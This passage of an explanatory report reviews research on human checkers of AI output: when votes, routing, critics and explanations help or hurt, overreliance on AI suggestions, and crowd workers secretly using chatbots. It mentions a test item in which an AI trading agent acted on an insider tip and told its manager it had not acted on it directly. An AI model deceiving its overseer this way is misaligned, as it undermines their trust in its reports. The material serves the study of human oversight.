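Beating the AI is harder. The tree's answer differs from the AI's only when both people contradict the AI. They fix an error if both are right and the AI is wrong, which has probability *p*²(1 − *a*), and they spoil a right answer with probability (1 − *p*)²*a*. The tree is therefore better than the AI only if *p*²(1 − *a*) is greater than (1 − *p*)²*a*, which rearranges to:

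*a < p² ÷ [p² + (1 − p)²]*

The right-hand side is the chance that two independent people who agree with each other are right. If each person is right 75% of the time, it is 0.5625 ÷ 0.625 = 90%, so the tree improves on an AI that is 80% accurate but makes one that is 95% accurate worse. The AI accuracy above which the tree makes results worse is 69% if each person is right 60% of the time, and almost 99% if each is right 90% of the time.

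The researchers then applied the tree to six existing datasets by combining the recorded answers of people and machines:

| Decision | People | Tree's gain over a three-person vote |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, dermoscope images | 157 dermatologists | 10.4 points |
| Skin cancer, other photographs | 145 dermatologists | 8.5 points |
| Whether a video is a deepfake | 132 people from Prolific | 7.9 points |
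| Whether a defendant will be rearrested | 400 people from Mechanical Turk | 2.3 points |
| World events (Hybrid Forecasting Competition) | 111 people from Mechanical Turk | 10.4 points |
| World events (ForecastBench) | 500 people from Prolific and Facebook | 4.5 points |

The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the vote. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six datasets. This was true for dermatologists as well as crowd workers, and even for the rearrest predictions, where the machine was only slightly better than people. The machines included a simple statistical model that used a defendant's age and criminal record, and a language model from 2024. With a stronger AI and the same people, the gap in accuracy between the tree and the machine would probably be wider.

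Shared errors help explain why the tree never beat the machine. The 90% limit assumes that two people who agree answered independently. Berger and colleagues model dependence by letting the second person sometimes copy the first. If each person is right 75% of the time and the second copies the first in 40% of cases, both are right 63.75% of the time and both are wrong 13.75% of the time. The limit then falls from 90% to 82% (0.6375 ÷ 0.775), even if neither person shares any errors with the AI. In five of the six datasets, people's answers were more closely related to each other's than to the machine's.

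The tree therefore suits an organization that needs a person to approve every decision but wants to use fewer people. If accuracy is the only goal, the machine alone is the better choice on these data.

### How shared errors shrink the opportunity

Overlap between human and AI errors reduces what any combination of the two can achieve. Take again the AI that is right on 800 of 1,000 questions and the committee that is right on 750. If their errors were independent, the committee would be right on 75% of the AI's 200 errors, so the opportunity to correct the AI would be 150 questions, or 15%. In the example, people are right on only half of the AI's errors:

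| | If errors were independent | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 650 |
| Only the AI right (risk) | 200 | 150 |
| Only the people right (opportunity) | 150 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 100 |
| Oracle accuracy | 95% | 90% |

The overlap lowers both risk and opportunity by 50 questions, because the difference between them always equals how many more questions the AI gets right than the people do.

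A correlation can express the same overlap. If *h* is the committee's accuracy, then:

*opportunity = h(1 − a) − correlation × √[a(1 − a)h(1 − h)]*

In the example, the correlation is 0.29 and the square root is 0.173, so the opportunity is 15% − 5% = 10%.

Recent measurements show even more overlap in errors. In Shi and colleagues' data, the opportunity was 12.7%, compared with about 21.7% if errors had been independent. In Xu and colleagues' data, it was 8.9%, compared with about 15.5%. People's errors still overlap less with a model's than a second model's errors do. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, and 0.60 between those of two models.

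### When the accuracies are uncertain

All of these formulas treat the accuracies and the correlation as known, but a designer with a new task, model or group of workers has to guess some of them. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a second opinion is guaranteed to help despite this uncertainty.

In one model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity, such as the size of an effect in a planned experiment. The person knows how accurate their own estimates are and how closely the AI's estimates follow them, but not how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth. The aim is to find a rule for combining the two estimates that never does worse than the person alone, for any plausible level of AI accuracy, and sometimes does better.

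If the person knew the AI's quality exactly, any extra information in its estimates would be useful, even if the two made similar errors. With uncertainty, the sign of the correlation matters. When the errors are negatively correlated, meaning that the AI tends to be too low when the person is too high, a cautious rule is guaranteed to help as long as the AI's estimates follow the truth at least a little. When the errors are positively correlated, such a rule exists only if:

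*worst-case shared error < lowest plausible link between AI and truth × share of the person's variation that is noise*

The first two quantities are covariances, which measure how strongly two things vary together. If the lowest plausible link is 0.5 and half of the variation in the person's estimates is noise, the guarantee requires a shared error below 0.25. If the person is better and only a fifth of the variation is noise, the limit falls to 0.10. The guarantee is easiest to get when the person is bad at the task, which Byun and Wilder interpret as a move toward automation rather than complementarity.

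The mathematics doesn't depend on which source is human, so the same condition applies when an operator knows the AI's accuracy well but is unsure about a new crowd. A more accurate AI has less noise, so even a small overlap between its errors and the crowd's removes the guarantee that the crowd's answers will help. The crowd might still help, but the operator would have to measure its accuracy to know.

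Byun and Wilder then compared forecasts by people with forecasts by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The errors were positively correlated in both datasets, at 0.963 for questions from ForecastBench and 0.216 for the results of 43 social science experiments. The ForecastBench figure may overstate the overlap, because part of the correlation could come from a scaling problem that both sets of forecasts share. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, worse than the 0.25 from giving every yes-or-no event a 50% chance, and adjusting their scale reduced the error to 0.154.

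Telling the model to take a contrarian view reduced the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and to −0.338 on the experiments, the only time a prompt change made it negative. But an AI can disagree with people more often without being right more often when it does, and the benefit was small. Combining the two sources lowered the adjusted human error by about 6% on the experiments and by less than 1% on ForecastBench.

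### What to measure before adding checkers

A designer can obtain most of the necessary figures from one trial, in which checkers judge AI outputs with reference answers and other people redo the same items without seeing the AI's version:

| Measurement | What it determines |
|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy on a random sample of outputs | How many errors there are to fix |
| The share of the AI's own errors that checkers reject | How many of them the check can fix |
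| The share of right outputs that checkers reject | How much damage the check can do |
| Redo accuracy, separately for the AI's errors and its right outputs | Whether a rejection leads to a better output |
| The correlation between different workers' errors | How many votes are worth buying |
| The correlation between people's and the AI's errors | The most that any combination could gain |
| The cost of a check, of a redo and of each kind of error | Whether the gain is worth its price |

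The redo should cover a sample of approved outputs as well as rejected ones. Otherwise the designer learns how well people do on rejected outputs only, and can't fill in the table of right and wrong answers required for the last two accuracy measurements.

Collecting enough of the AI's errors for the sample can take a lot of grading. If the AI is 98% accurate, the designer has to grade about 5,000 outputs to find 100 errors. Planting artificial errors takes less work, but they may be easier for checkers to spot than the AI's real ones. Planting many would also make errors more common than they will be in use, so checkers might be more alert in the trial than afterwards.

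Even a trial of this size may not show whether the check helps. Suppose checkers reject 70 of the 100 errors and 50 of 1,000 right outputs, and the redo is known to be right 80% of the time. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points for the share of errors rejected and 1.4 for the share of right outputs rejected. For an AI that is 98% accurate, the check could then do anything from lowering accuracy by about 0.3 points to raising it by about 0.5. The designer can still decide using the upper end of that range, where the check produces one more right answer for every 180 or so outputs. At 10 cents per output, that would cost about $18 for each error removed.

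## Whether people catch errors after seeing the AI's answer

The break-even formulas use a fixed value for a checker's skill, but accuracy also depends on what the checker can see when deciding. Suppose a worker has to find a company's carbon emissions in a table. Without help, the worker has to understand the table. A worker who sees that an AI answered 533, and has to judge whether that is correct, may just look for a 533.

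Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, explain such behavior with four habits that earlier researchers had described in people who check survey data. People save effort where they can, rely on shortcuts such as first impressions, trust sources they like, and accept a system's output too readily because they expect it to follow some logic. They can also start from a displayed number and adjust too little, which is called anchoring, and an explanation can lead them to believe a wrong answer.

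The strength of these effects depends on what the checker sees:

- **Independent answering:** the checker sees the question but not the AI's answer, and a program compares the two answers.
- **Approval:** the checker sees the AI's answer and accepts, rejects or corrects it.
- **Evidence without a verdict:** the checker sees material that the AI has collected, such as quotations from web pages, but not its conclusion.

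Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer. Counting how often people do this doesn't show how many of their errors were caused by seeing the AI's answer, because they would have got some of those items wrong anyway. To measure the effect, researchers have to compare these people with others who answered the same items without seeing the AI's answer.

Showing every worker the same AI answer also makes voting less useful. Suppose each of three workers would be right 60% of the time on items that the AI gets wrong, so their majority would be right 65% of the time. If seeing the AI's answer lowers each worker's accuracy to 40%, the majority's accuracy falls to 35%, a drop of 30 points compared with 20 for each worker. The requester may mistake the results for good work, because workers who follow the same wrong suggestion agree with each other.

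### How people review AI suggestions

Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people on Prolific to check emissions figures from company reports. The researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves so that they could control the mistakes. Everyone saw the same ten tables, but the first three suggestions were all right for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. The researchers scored only the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

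Participants judged about two-thirds of these suggestions correctly, and their success depended heavily on the kind of mistake. They caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. In one table, only 21% of participants recognized that the suggestion was right, which required knowledge of two accounting methods. Many of the failures probably came from a lack of knowledge. The experiment can't show how many came from showing participants the suggestions, because it had no group that worked without them.

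Beck and colleagues tested three changes that an operator might make. The first was to require a corrected value from anyone who rejected a suggestion. Kamar and Manikonda had worried that workers would approve captions to save effort, and Beck and colleagues found that this worry was justified. When rejecting took more work, people rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68%) than without it (66%). That difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work could even be an advantage when the AI is very accurate, because wrong rejections then do more damage than missed errors.

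The second change was a bonus of £0.75, on top of the basic £1.95, for the most accurate tenth of participants. It made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, but even a larger one can't help people who lack the knowledge they need. The third change was to start with three right or three wrong suggestions, which had no clear effect on how people judged the rest.

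Attitudes toward AI mattered more. Some participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. Those with a less favorable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. But four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which gave an advantage to anyone who rejected a lot, so the result doesn't mean that an operator should hire skeptics.

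Suppose a skeptic catches 75% of errors and rejects 35% of right answers, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 25%. With this experiment's mix of right and wrong suggestions, the skeptic judges 71% of them correctly and the enthusiast 66%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the skeptic would judge only 66% correctly and the enthusiast 74%.

### How AI help reduced people's corrections

Shi and colleagues compared people with and without AI help on the same questions, so their study is the best evidence on the effect of that help. The questions came from eight datasets and included whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and which statements about a culture were true. A committee usually combined three people's votes.

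Unaided committees were nearly as accurate as Sonnet, and they could have corrected it on 12.7% of the questions. On seven of the eight datasets, they correctly answered more of the questions Sonnet got wrong than Google's Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

The researchers then tried two forms of help. In the first, workers saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, each with a short argument. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, to discourage workers from just picking the one Sonnet rated most likely. In the second, Gemini divided each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Workers could edit those answers, and they answered the remaining questions themselves before reviewing a combined answer.

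This table gives the accuracy of committees. The column for questions that the AI got right is calculated from the study's other figures:

| Committees | AI wrong | AI right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| Sonnet's three candidate answers | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

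The totals hardly changed, but people with help were right more often where the AI was right and much less often where it was wrong. An operator who wants people to correct the AI would have lost two-fifths or more of their useful corrections, even though the last column alone makes Gemini's help look mildly useful. With Sonnet's candidates, the opportunity fell from 12.7% of all questions to about 7%, which lowered the oracle's accuracy from 78.0% to about 72%.

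Showing workers alternative answers didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its listed answers was right, only 11% of workers who chose a listed answer picked the right one in the deception dataset, and 16% did in a dataset about which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. Xu and colleagues saw something similar when they showed workers two candidate answers. Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on the cultural questions it had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so most workers there were reviewing the AI's work and had nothing left to answer themselves.

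In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after an insider's tip, then told its manager about the tip but claimed not to have acted on it directly. The reference answer was that this message was not deceptive, because it disclosed the tip. All three unaided workers agreed. All three workers who saw Sonnet's candidate answers called the message deceptive, but they reported less confidence than the unaided workers. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to send this question to people, which would have corrected Sonnet's error only if those people were unaided.

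Some of the lost corrections matter for safety. Unaided committees recognized unsafe detailed plans for a household robot 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for committees given Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% for those given Gemini's smaller questions.

Both forms of help were more useful on questions about when laws or medical facts justify treating groups differently, where each raised committees' accuracy by more than 30 points. Unaided people did badly on these questions and the AI did well, so following the AI could correct many of their mistakes and introduce few new ones.

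### How far to trust these results

Shi and colleagues tested the conditions in separate studies on Prolific between July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each form of help also used a different model, so the effects of the method and the model can't be separated.

Neither assistant could search the web, but the versions of Sonnet and Gemini used as the AI in the comparison could on two datasets, which contain 39% of the questions. Workers may therefore have seen wrong advice on questions that the table counts as right for the AI. This probably explains why Sonnet's candidates lowered committees' accuracy on factual questions by 26.3 points. Without the factual dataset, committees that saw the candidates would have been about 1.3 points more accurate overall than unaided ones, instead of 0.8 points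 less accurate.

The researchers have not published the human ratings, citing participants' privacy, so outsiders can't recheck the analysis. Even so, the main pattern appeared with two methods and two models. It also matches the result of the fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, where workers who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did worse on the sentences the AI got wrong.

Routing didn't make up for the lost corrections. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, calibration method and human-model pairing. For each one, they used the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which biases the results upward. The average was still 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

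Over all 3,163 test questions, a simple rule did slightly better than Sonnet alone, which scored 67.0%. The rule used whichever source, the committee or Sonnet, gave the more consistent answers. It reached 67.9% with committees that had not seen Sonnet's candidate answers, but only 67.4% with committees that had.

### Whether explanations expose errors

An explanation could reduce overreliance if it let checkers see where the AI went wrong. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability and propose a way to measure it:

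1. Show a rater the question and the AI's answer, and ask whether the answer is right.
2. Sort the items into four groups, according to whether the AI's answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly.
3. Show the same items with the AI's explanation, and measure how often raters judge them correctly in each group.
4. Average the four accuracies, giving each group equal weight.

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer without reading it judges 90% of them correctly. The same rater averages 50% on this measure, scoring 100% in the two groups where the AI was right and 0% in the two where it was wrong.

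Three AI models served as the raters for most of the study. To check that people behave similarly, the researchers also recruited 19 university students who had passed a test in checking solutions to math problems. Each student judged 16 answers to competition problems, eight with explanations and eight without. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them. With about 150 judgements of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that explanations make people less accurate. But it also gives no sign that explanations help people who can work out the problem themselves.

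When the AI raters had to respond immediately, explanations raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. Letting them reason before giving a verdict, without an explanation, raised it about as much, to 85.0%. An explanation may therefore mostly replace thinking that the checker would otherwise have to do, which saves effort but doesn't add an independent check.

More accurate models did not write more useful explanations. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest verifiability, mainly because raters accepted more of their wrong answers. The researchers also followed two models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through their training. At one stage, Tulu's explanations led raters to reject 71.7% of the wrong answers to school math problems that they had at first accepted. After further training to produce responses people prefer, that fell to 60.2%.

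Zhu and colleagues suggest that this later training makes wrong explanations more fluent and therefore more convincing. Alternatively, better models may make their mistakes on harder questions, where errors are difficult to spot however the model explains them. The four groups partly account for difficulty, but the study didn't compare different models' explanations for the same wrong answers. Either way, checkers may catch a smaller share of the AI's remaining errors as it improves.

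Changing the style of an explanation didn't reliably help. On the school math problems, rewriting the explanation in numbered steps, in formal language or in simpler words lowered the score for all three models tested. Making uncertain answers sound uncertain didn't help much either, because the wrong answers often weren't among the uncertain ones.

Two methods that added information did work. In the first, a model compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which helped with math. In the second, a stronger model checked each factual claim and marked the doubtful ones, which helped with factual questions. However, an operator with access to the stronger model could also have it answer the questions directly.

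People may benefit more from a clear layout than AI raters do. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people each check ten AI solutions to school math problems and identify the wrong step in any incorrect solution. One group read ordinary text. The other three could move through the solution with buttons and saw it as highlighted steps, simple code, or a diagram linking each number to the numbers it came from.

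| Format | Errors detected | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The diagram helped people find more errors in less time. But everyone saw some form of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better without one. Zhou and colleagues also drew the solutions from a pool of 450 faulty and 50 correct ones. Real AI output has far fewer errors, and a format that makes people suspicious would do well in a test with so many. The problems were also easy to check because everything participants needed was on the screen.

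### AI critics for human reviewers

An assistant can also look for reasons to reject an answer. Such an assistant, called a critic, is a model that finds mistakes in another model's output and describes them to the checker. The best-known test is from OpenAI. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a critic based on GPT-4 that comments on code written by ChatGPT.

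To train the critic, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew about at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it or merely sounded expert. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings, and trained the critic to write critiques that the second model rated highly.

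The human reviewers were more skilled than typical crowd workers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. The critic still caught more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with natural errors, contractors preferred the critic's critiques to a person's in 63% of comparisons, without knowing who had written each one.

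Reviewers who started from the critic's comments wrote more complete reviews than unaided reviewers, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's own. They often deleted comments but less often added new ones, and together with the critic they caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone. The people therefore contributed mainly by removing false alarms. This helps a programmer who has to act on the review, but an operator who only wants to find as many bugs as possible could use the critic alone.

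This help might work better than a list of candidate answers because a critic's comment refers to a particular line of code, and the reviewer can run the code to check it. A worker who reads that a message "seems deceptive" has nothing similar to test. But reviewers can also rely too much on a critic. McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could mislead people into mistakes they would not have made alone.

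These results come from an early model and from experienced reviewers, so they are weak evidence about crowd workers who check current AI. The newer results from Shi and colleagues don't contradict them, because neither form of help they tested was a critic. More recently, Zhu and colleagues tested a similar idea. In their second method for improving explanations, a model marks doubtful claims, but they measured its benefit with AI raters.

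### Answering first

An operator could ask people to answer before showing them the AI's answer, then let them change their answers. The first answer is independent of the AI's, and the operator can keep it even if the person later follows the AI.

For the final answers to beat the AI's, people must be able to tell when to change their minds. Take 1,000 questions with the same proportions as in Shi and colleagues' data. Unaided committees are right on 625 and Sonnet on 653. Only Sonnet is right on 155, and only the people are right on 127. Let *x* be the share of the 155 on which people switch to Sonnet's right answer, and *y* the share of the 127 on which they switch to its wrong one. If nothing changes on the other questions, then:

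*final right answers = 625 + 155x − 127y*

If people switch equally often in both cases (*x* = *y*), the total is 625 + 28*x*, which only reaches Sonnet's 653 if they always switch. If they switch on 80% of the 155 questions and 50% of the 127, the total is about 686, which is better than either source alone. Each person in this design acts as a router and needs the ability to recognize the AI's errors, which automatic routers have lacked.

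The evidence that answering first helps is mixed. Shi and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both cite a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and others on designs that make people think before they accept advice. Shi and colleagues list the study's approach among those that work better than ordinary explanations. Zhu and colleagues note that such designs reduce overreliance without making people better at telling which advice to follow. Both can be true, because people can accept fewer wrong answers by accepting less advice overall.

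Having people answer before they see the AI's answer also takes more effort than having them approve it, and saving effort is what makes approval attractive. Answering first is best suited to cases where the operator wants independent answers anyway, for a vote or a router. The operator could then show the AI's answer only to people who disagreed with it, since the others have nothing to reconsider.

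### Evidence without a verdict

Showing workers evidence without a verdict has better support so far, because quotations alone helped the less experienced workers in the fact-checking study. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this approach further, especially on confident but wrong answers.

Even when the AI's verdict is hidden, the rest of its output can mislead people. One question in Shi and colleagues' study asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer was right, but the three workers who had its help didn't see that answer. They saw smaller questions with some answers filled in, and each worker started from a different person Gemini had suggested. The three workers chose three different directors, all wrong. Of the three workers without AI help, one found the right director and two got it wrong.

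Material from an AI may be more useful to checkers when they can test it. A quotation comes from a source outside the AI, and the worker can see whether it supports the claim. Gemini's suggested birth years were further answers from the AI, so workers would have had to check those too. Even real quotations can mislead if the AI leaves out others that contradict its answer. A designer could reduce that risk by asking the AI to search for evidence on both sides, or by letting the worker search too.

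### A trial of what to show checkers

To find out which design preserves people's corrections, researchers could assign crowd workers at random to five conditions and use the same items in each:

- They answer without seeing any AI output.
- They approve or reject the AI's answer.
- They approve or reject it after reading a critic's comments.
- They see evidence that they can trace to a source, but no verdict.
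- They answer first, then see the AI's answer and may revise their own.

The items should include errors the AI naturally makes, at about the rate it makes them, including those it makes with high confidence. The assistant should have the same web access as the AI whose answers the researchers score. Researchers should also grade answers the same way in every condition. Shi and colleagues' software at first discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers to cultural questions because people had typed them in unexpected formats, compared with 0.08% in one of the conditions with AI help. Until the researchers fixed it, that difference alone produced most of the apparent benefit of AI help on those questions.

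The researchers should report, as their main result, workers' accuracy on the items the AI got wrong, alongside their accuracy on those it got right. They should also combine each group's answers with the AI's by a rule fixed in advance, then compare the accuracy and cost of the final outputs. They should measure time too, because in Shi and colleagues' data workers sometimes took much longer with help without becoming more accurate.

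Such a trial would be expensive. It would need about 340 items that the AI gets wrong to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 37% to 27% in committees' accuracy on those items. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that means 3,400 items in total. With three workers per item in each of five conditions, the researchers would have to collect about 51,000 judgements, roughly 40% more than Shi and colleagues did.

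## Whether crowd workers do the checking themselves and do it well

A researcher can hide the AI's answer from checkers but can't easily stop them from asking another AI. A worker judging whether a caption fits a photograph can give both to a chatbot and submit its answer. The operator has then paid for a human check but received a chatbot's output. If the chatbot runs on the same model that wrote the caption, it will probably miss many of the errors the check was meant to catch.

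### How many workers use chatbots

The first well-known estimate comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around June 1, 2023, they had 44 Mechanical Turk workers summarize abstracts of medical papers in about 100 words and paid them $1 per summary, or roughly $15 an hour. To recognize summaries written by a chatbot, they trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for a 2019 study and summaries that ChatGPT produced from the same instructions.

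The classifier gave each of the 46 new summaries a probability of being machine-written. It put 21 of them (46%) above 50% and 15 (33%) above a stricter cutoff of 98%, so the researchers estimated that 33–46% of the summaries involved a chatbot. Keystroke logs showed that workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier judged all five to be human-written, which supports the estimate. But with only 46 summaries, the 33% figure has a confidence interval from 20% to 45%.

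Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found a similar rate on Prolific in July 2023. They gave the same task to 168 workers and estimated that about a third used a chatbot.

The newest estimates differ widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk as likely chatbot users. All participants lived in the US and had approval rates above 98%, so a high approval rate did not rule out suspected chatbot use. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have worked together.

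Workers on Prolific may use chatbots too. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a study there in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text. At most 45% used a chatbot this way, because people also copy and paste for other reasons.

All of these workers had writing tasks, where a chatbot saves the most effort. Fewer workers might cheat on simple checks, because reading a caption and clicking "reject" may be quicker than consulting a chatbot. Workers are probably more tempted to use one for checks that require long reading or a web search.

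Even moderate chatbot use by workers can undermine a majority vote. Suppose an operator randomly assigns three workers to each output, and some workers copy their answers from the same chatbot. If 8% of workers do this, they form a majority in about 2% of the groups. That share rises to about 26% if 33% of workers copy the chatbot, and to about 93% if 84% do.

Secret chatbot use doesn't always make individual answers worse. In the Prolific study, the summaries that the classifier attributed to a chatbot kept 40.1% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31.2% for the others. But the operator could have bought the same answers more cheaply from the chatbot's developer, and models' errors overlap more with each other than with people's errors.

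Operators can no longer hire anyone on Mechanical Turk, the platform with the worst results. Amazon announced that it would close the platform on September 30, 2026, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. Its former workers may move to other platforms.

### What researchers notice

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. The most common reason for using a crowd was to evaluate the output of AI models, which means many of these researchers were employing people as checkers.

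The 44% depends on how hard researchers look, so it isn't an estimate of how many workers cheat. Researchers with more than five years' experience were more likely to report seeing AI-written answers (60%). Nearly all of the 44 researchers had expected the problem, but 10 of those who expected it took no precautions, half of them because they didn't know what to do. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data without any special treatment.

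### What detection can show

Xu and Malkin logged what participants did during the survey and flagged 46 of the 199. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted at least once per written question, and anyone who admitted to using AI. The table compares these rules with other signals. The results are Xu and Malkin's unless another study is cited.

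| Signal | Result | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | At least 97% accurate on test summaries in the 2023 Mechanical Turk study | It was built for one task and one chatbot |
| Admission | Nobody on Prolific admitted using AI, but 38.8% on Mechanical Turk did | People may lie or click at random |
| Human readers | They missed 11 of the 46 flagged participants and suspected 6 others | A worker can ask for less polished text |
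| Time taken | Flagged participants took a median of 607 seconds, and the others 372 | The difference could be due to chance |
| Comprehension question | 67.4% of flagged participants answered correctly, and 90.9% of the others | A chatbot can answer it easily |

In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use treated unusually fast work as a sign of it, but the completion times cast doubt on that sign. The comprehension result is also odd, because all the chatbots tested answered that question correctly. Xu and Malkin, who ran the test, suggest that some participants used a chatbot for the written questions and clicked carelessly through the rest, in which case failing the comprehension question was a sign of carelessness rather than chatbot use.

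Nobody knows which participants used a chatbot, so these figures measure how much the signals agree, not how accurate they are. Most of the signals also work badly for approve-or-reject checks, because a click contains no text to classify or read, and a worker can photograph the screen with a phone instead of copying anything.

Preventing chatbot use works better than detecting it, but not perfectly. In a second experiment on Prolific in July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues assigned 720 workers to different conditions. Directly asking workers not to use a chatbot and showing them the abstract as an image together cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. On Mechanical Turk in 2025, Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting but still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using a chatbot. They also found that 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about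 data policy. Blocking paste also removes the best evidence of who is using a chatbot.

Software agents that operate a web browser may make the logs obsolete. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin found that Anthropic's Claude agent could fill out the survey without producing any copy, paste or typing events. But when the survey included a request for answers from real people only, Claude refused in all 30 attempts, and an agent from the company Perplexity finished only 7 of 30. Such a request is easy to add and may stop some agents that a technical barrier wouldn't.

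### A score that needs no reference answers

For multiple-choice work, an operator can look for patterns in the workers' answers. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score that measures how much workers' answers have in common beyond what a chatbot could have supplied. The operator needs several workers' answers to each question and must collect a chatbot's answers to at least some of the questions.

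The calculation has three steps:

1. Sort the questions by the chatbot's answer, for example into outputs that it would approve and outputs that it would reject.
2. Within each group, measure how often a worker agrees with another worker on the same question, and subtract how often their answers to two different questions agree.
3. Average the results, weighting each group by its size.

For example, two honest workers might check 100 outputs that the chatbot would approve. They both approve 75, both reject 15 and disagree on 10, with each approving 80 in total. Their verdicts on the same output agree 90% of the time. Their verdicts on two different outputs agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The score is the difference, 0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22, which reflects faults that both workers noticed and the chatbot missed.

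A worker who copies the chatbot approves all 100 outputs and so agrees with an honest worker on 80% of them. But their answers also match 80% of the time when the two are judging different outputs, so the copier scores zero. Someone who rejects 20% at random also scores zero. Because the method subtracts agreement on different outputs, nobody can score well just by always giving the most common answer.

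The method can defeat every kind of cheating only if the operator's chatbot answers account for nearly everything that the cheaters' answers share with each other and with the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested five language models and found that this usually isn't so, even when the operator and the cheater use the same model. When they did use the same model, two people's answers generally had more in common than a person's and a chatbot's, or two chatbots'. This weaker condition is enough for the method to catch workers who copy or guess on some questions and answer the rest honestly, but not workers who first form an opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's.

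Zhang and colleagues tested the score on labels for 3,459 social media comments and on 10,461 comparisons of two AI answers. They replaced up to 20% of the workers with simulated users of GPT-4, up to 20% with random guessers and up to 20% with workers who nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows the AUROC, which here is the chance that a real worker scores higher than a simulated cheater:

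| Judgement | Dawid and Skene's method | Score without the chatbot's answers | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the comment hateful? | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Is it offensive? | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Is it toxic? | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Which AI answer is better? | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The chatbot's answers helped little with the comments but a lot with the comparisons. Real cheaters may be harder to catch than simulated ones, especially if they use a model that the operator hasn't tried. When only a few workers cheat, or when they use different models, older methods such as Dawid and Skene's also work well.

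The score measures shared information rather than accuracy, so workers who share a misconception score well. Zhang and colleagues warn that it could reward the wrong people if language models are much better than humans at the task. This makes the score less useful when workers are checking a strong AI, because a skilled worker may have little to add on most items. Some real workers also scored below the average cheater, so a low score could justify inspecting someone's work but not withholding their pay.

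### Four ordinary quality controls

Workers who don't use a chatbot can still do a bad job. Paying per task encourages them to rush. At ten cents per check, a worker who spends a minute on each earns $6 an hour, while one who spends 15 seconds earns $24. Some workers try hard but misunderstand the instructions or lack the necessary knowledge. Operators commonly use four remedies, each of which addresses only some of these problems.

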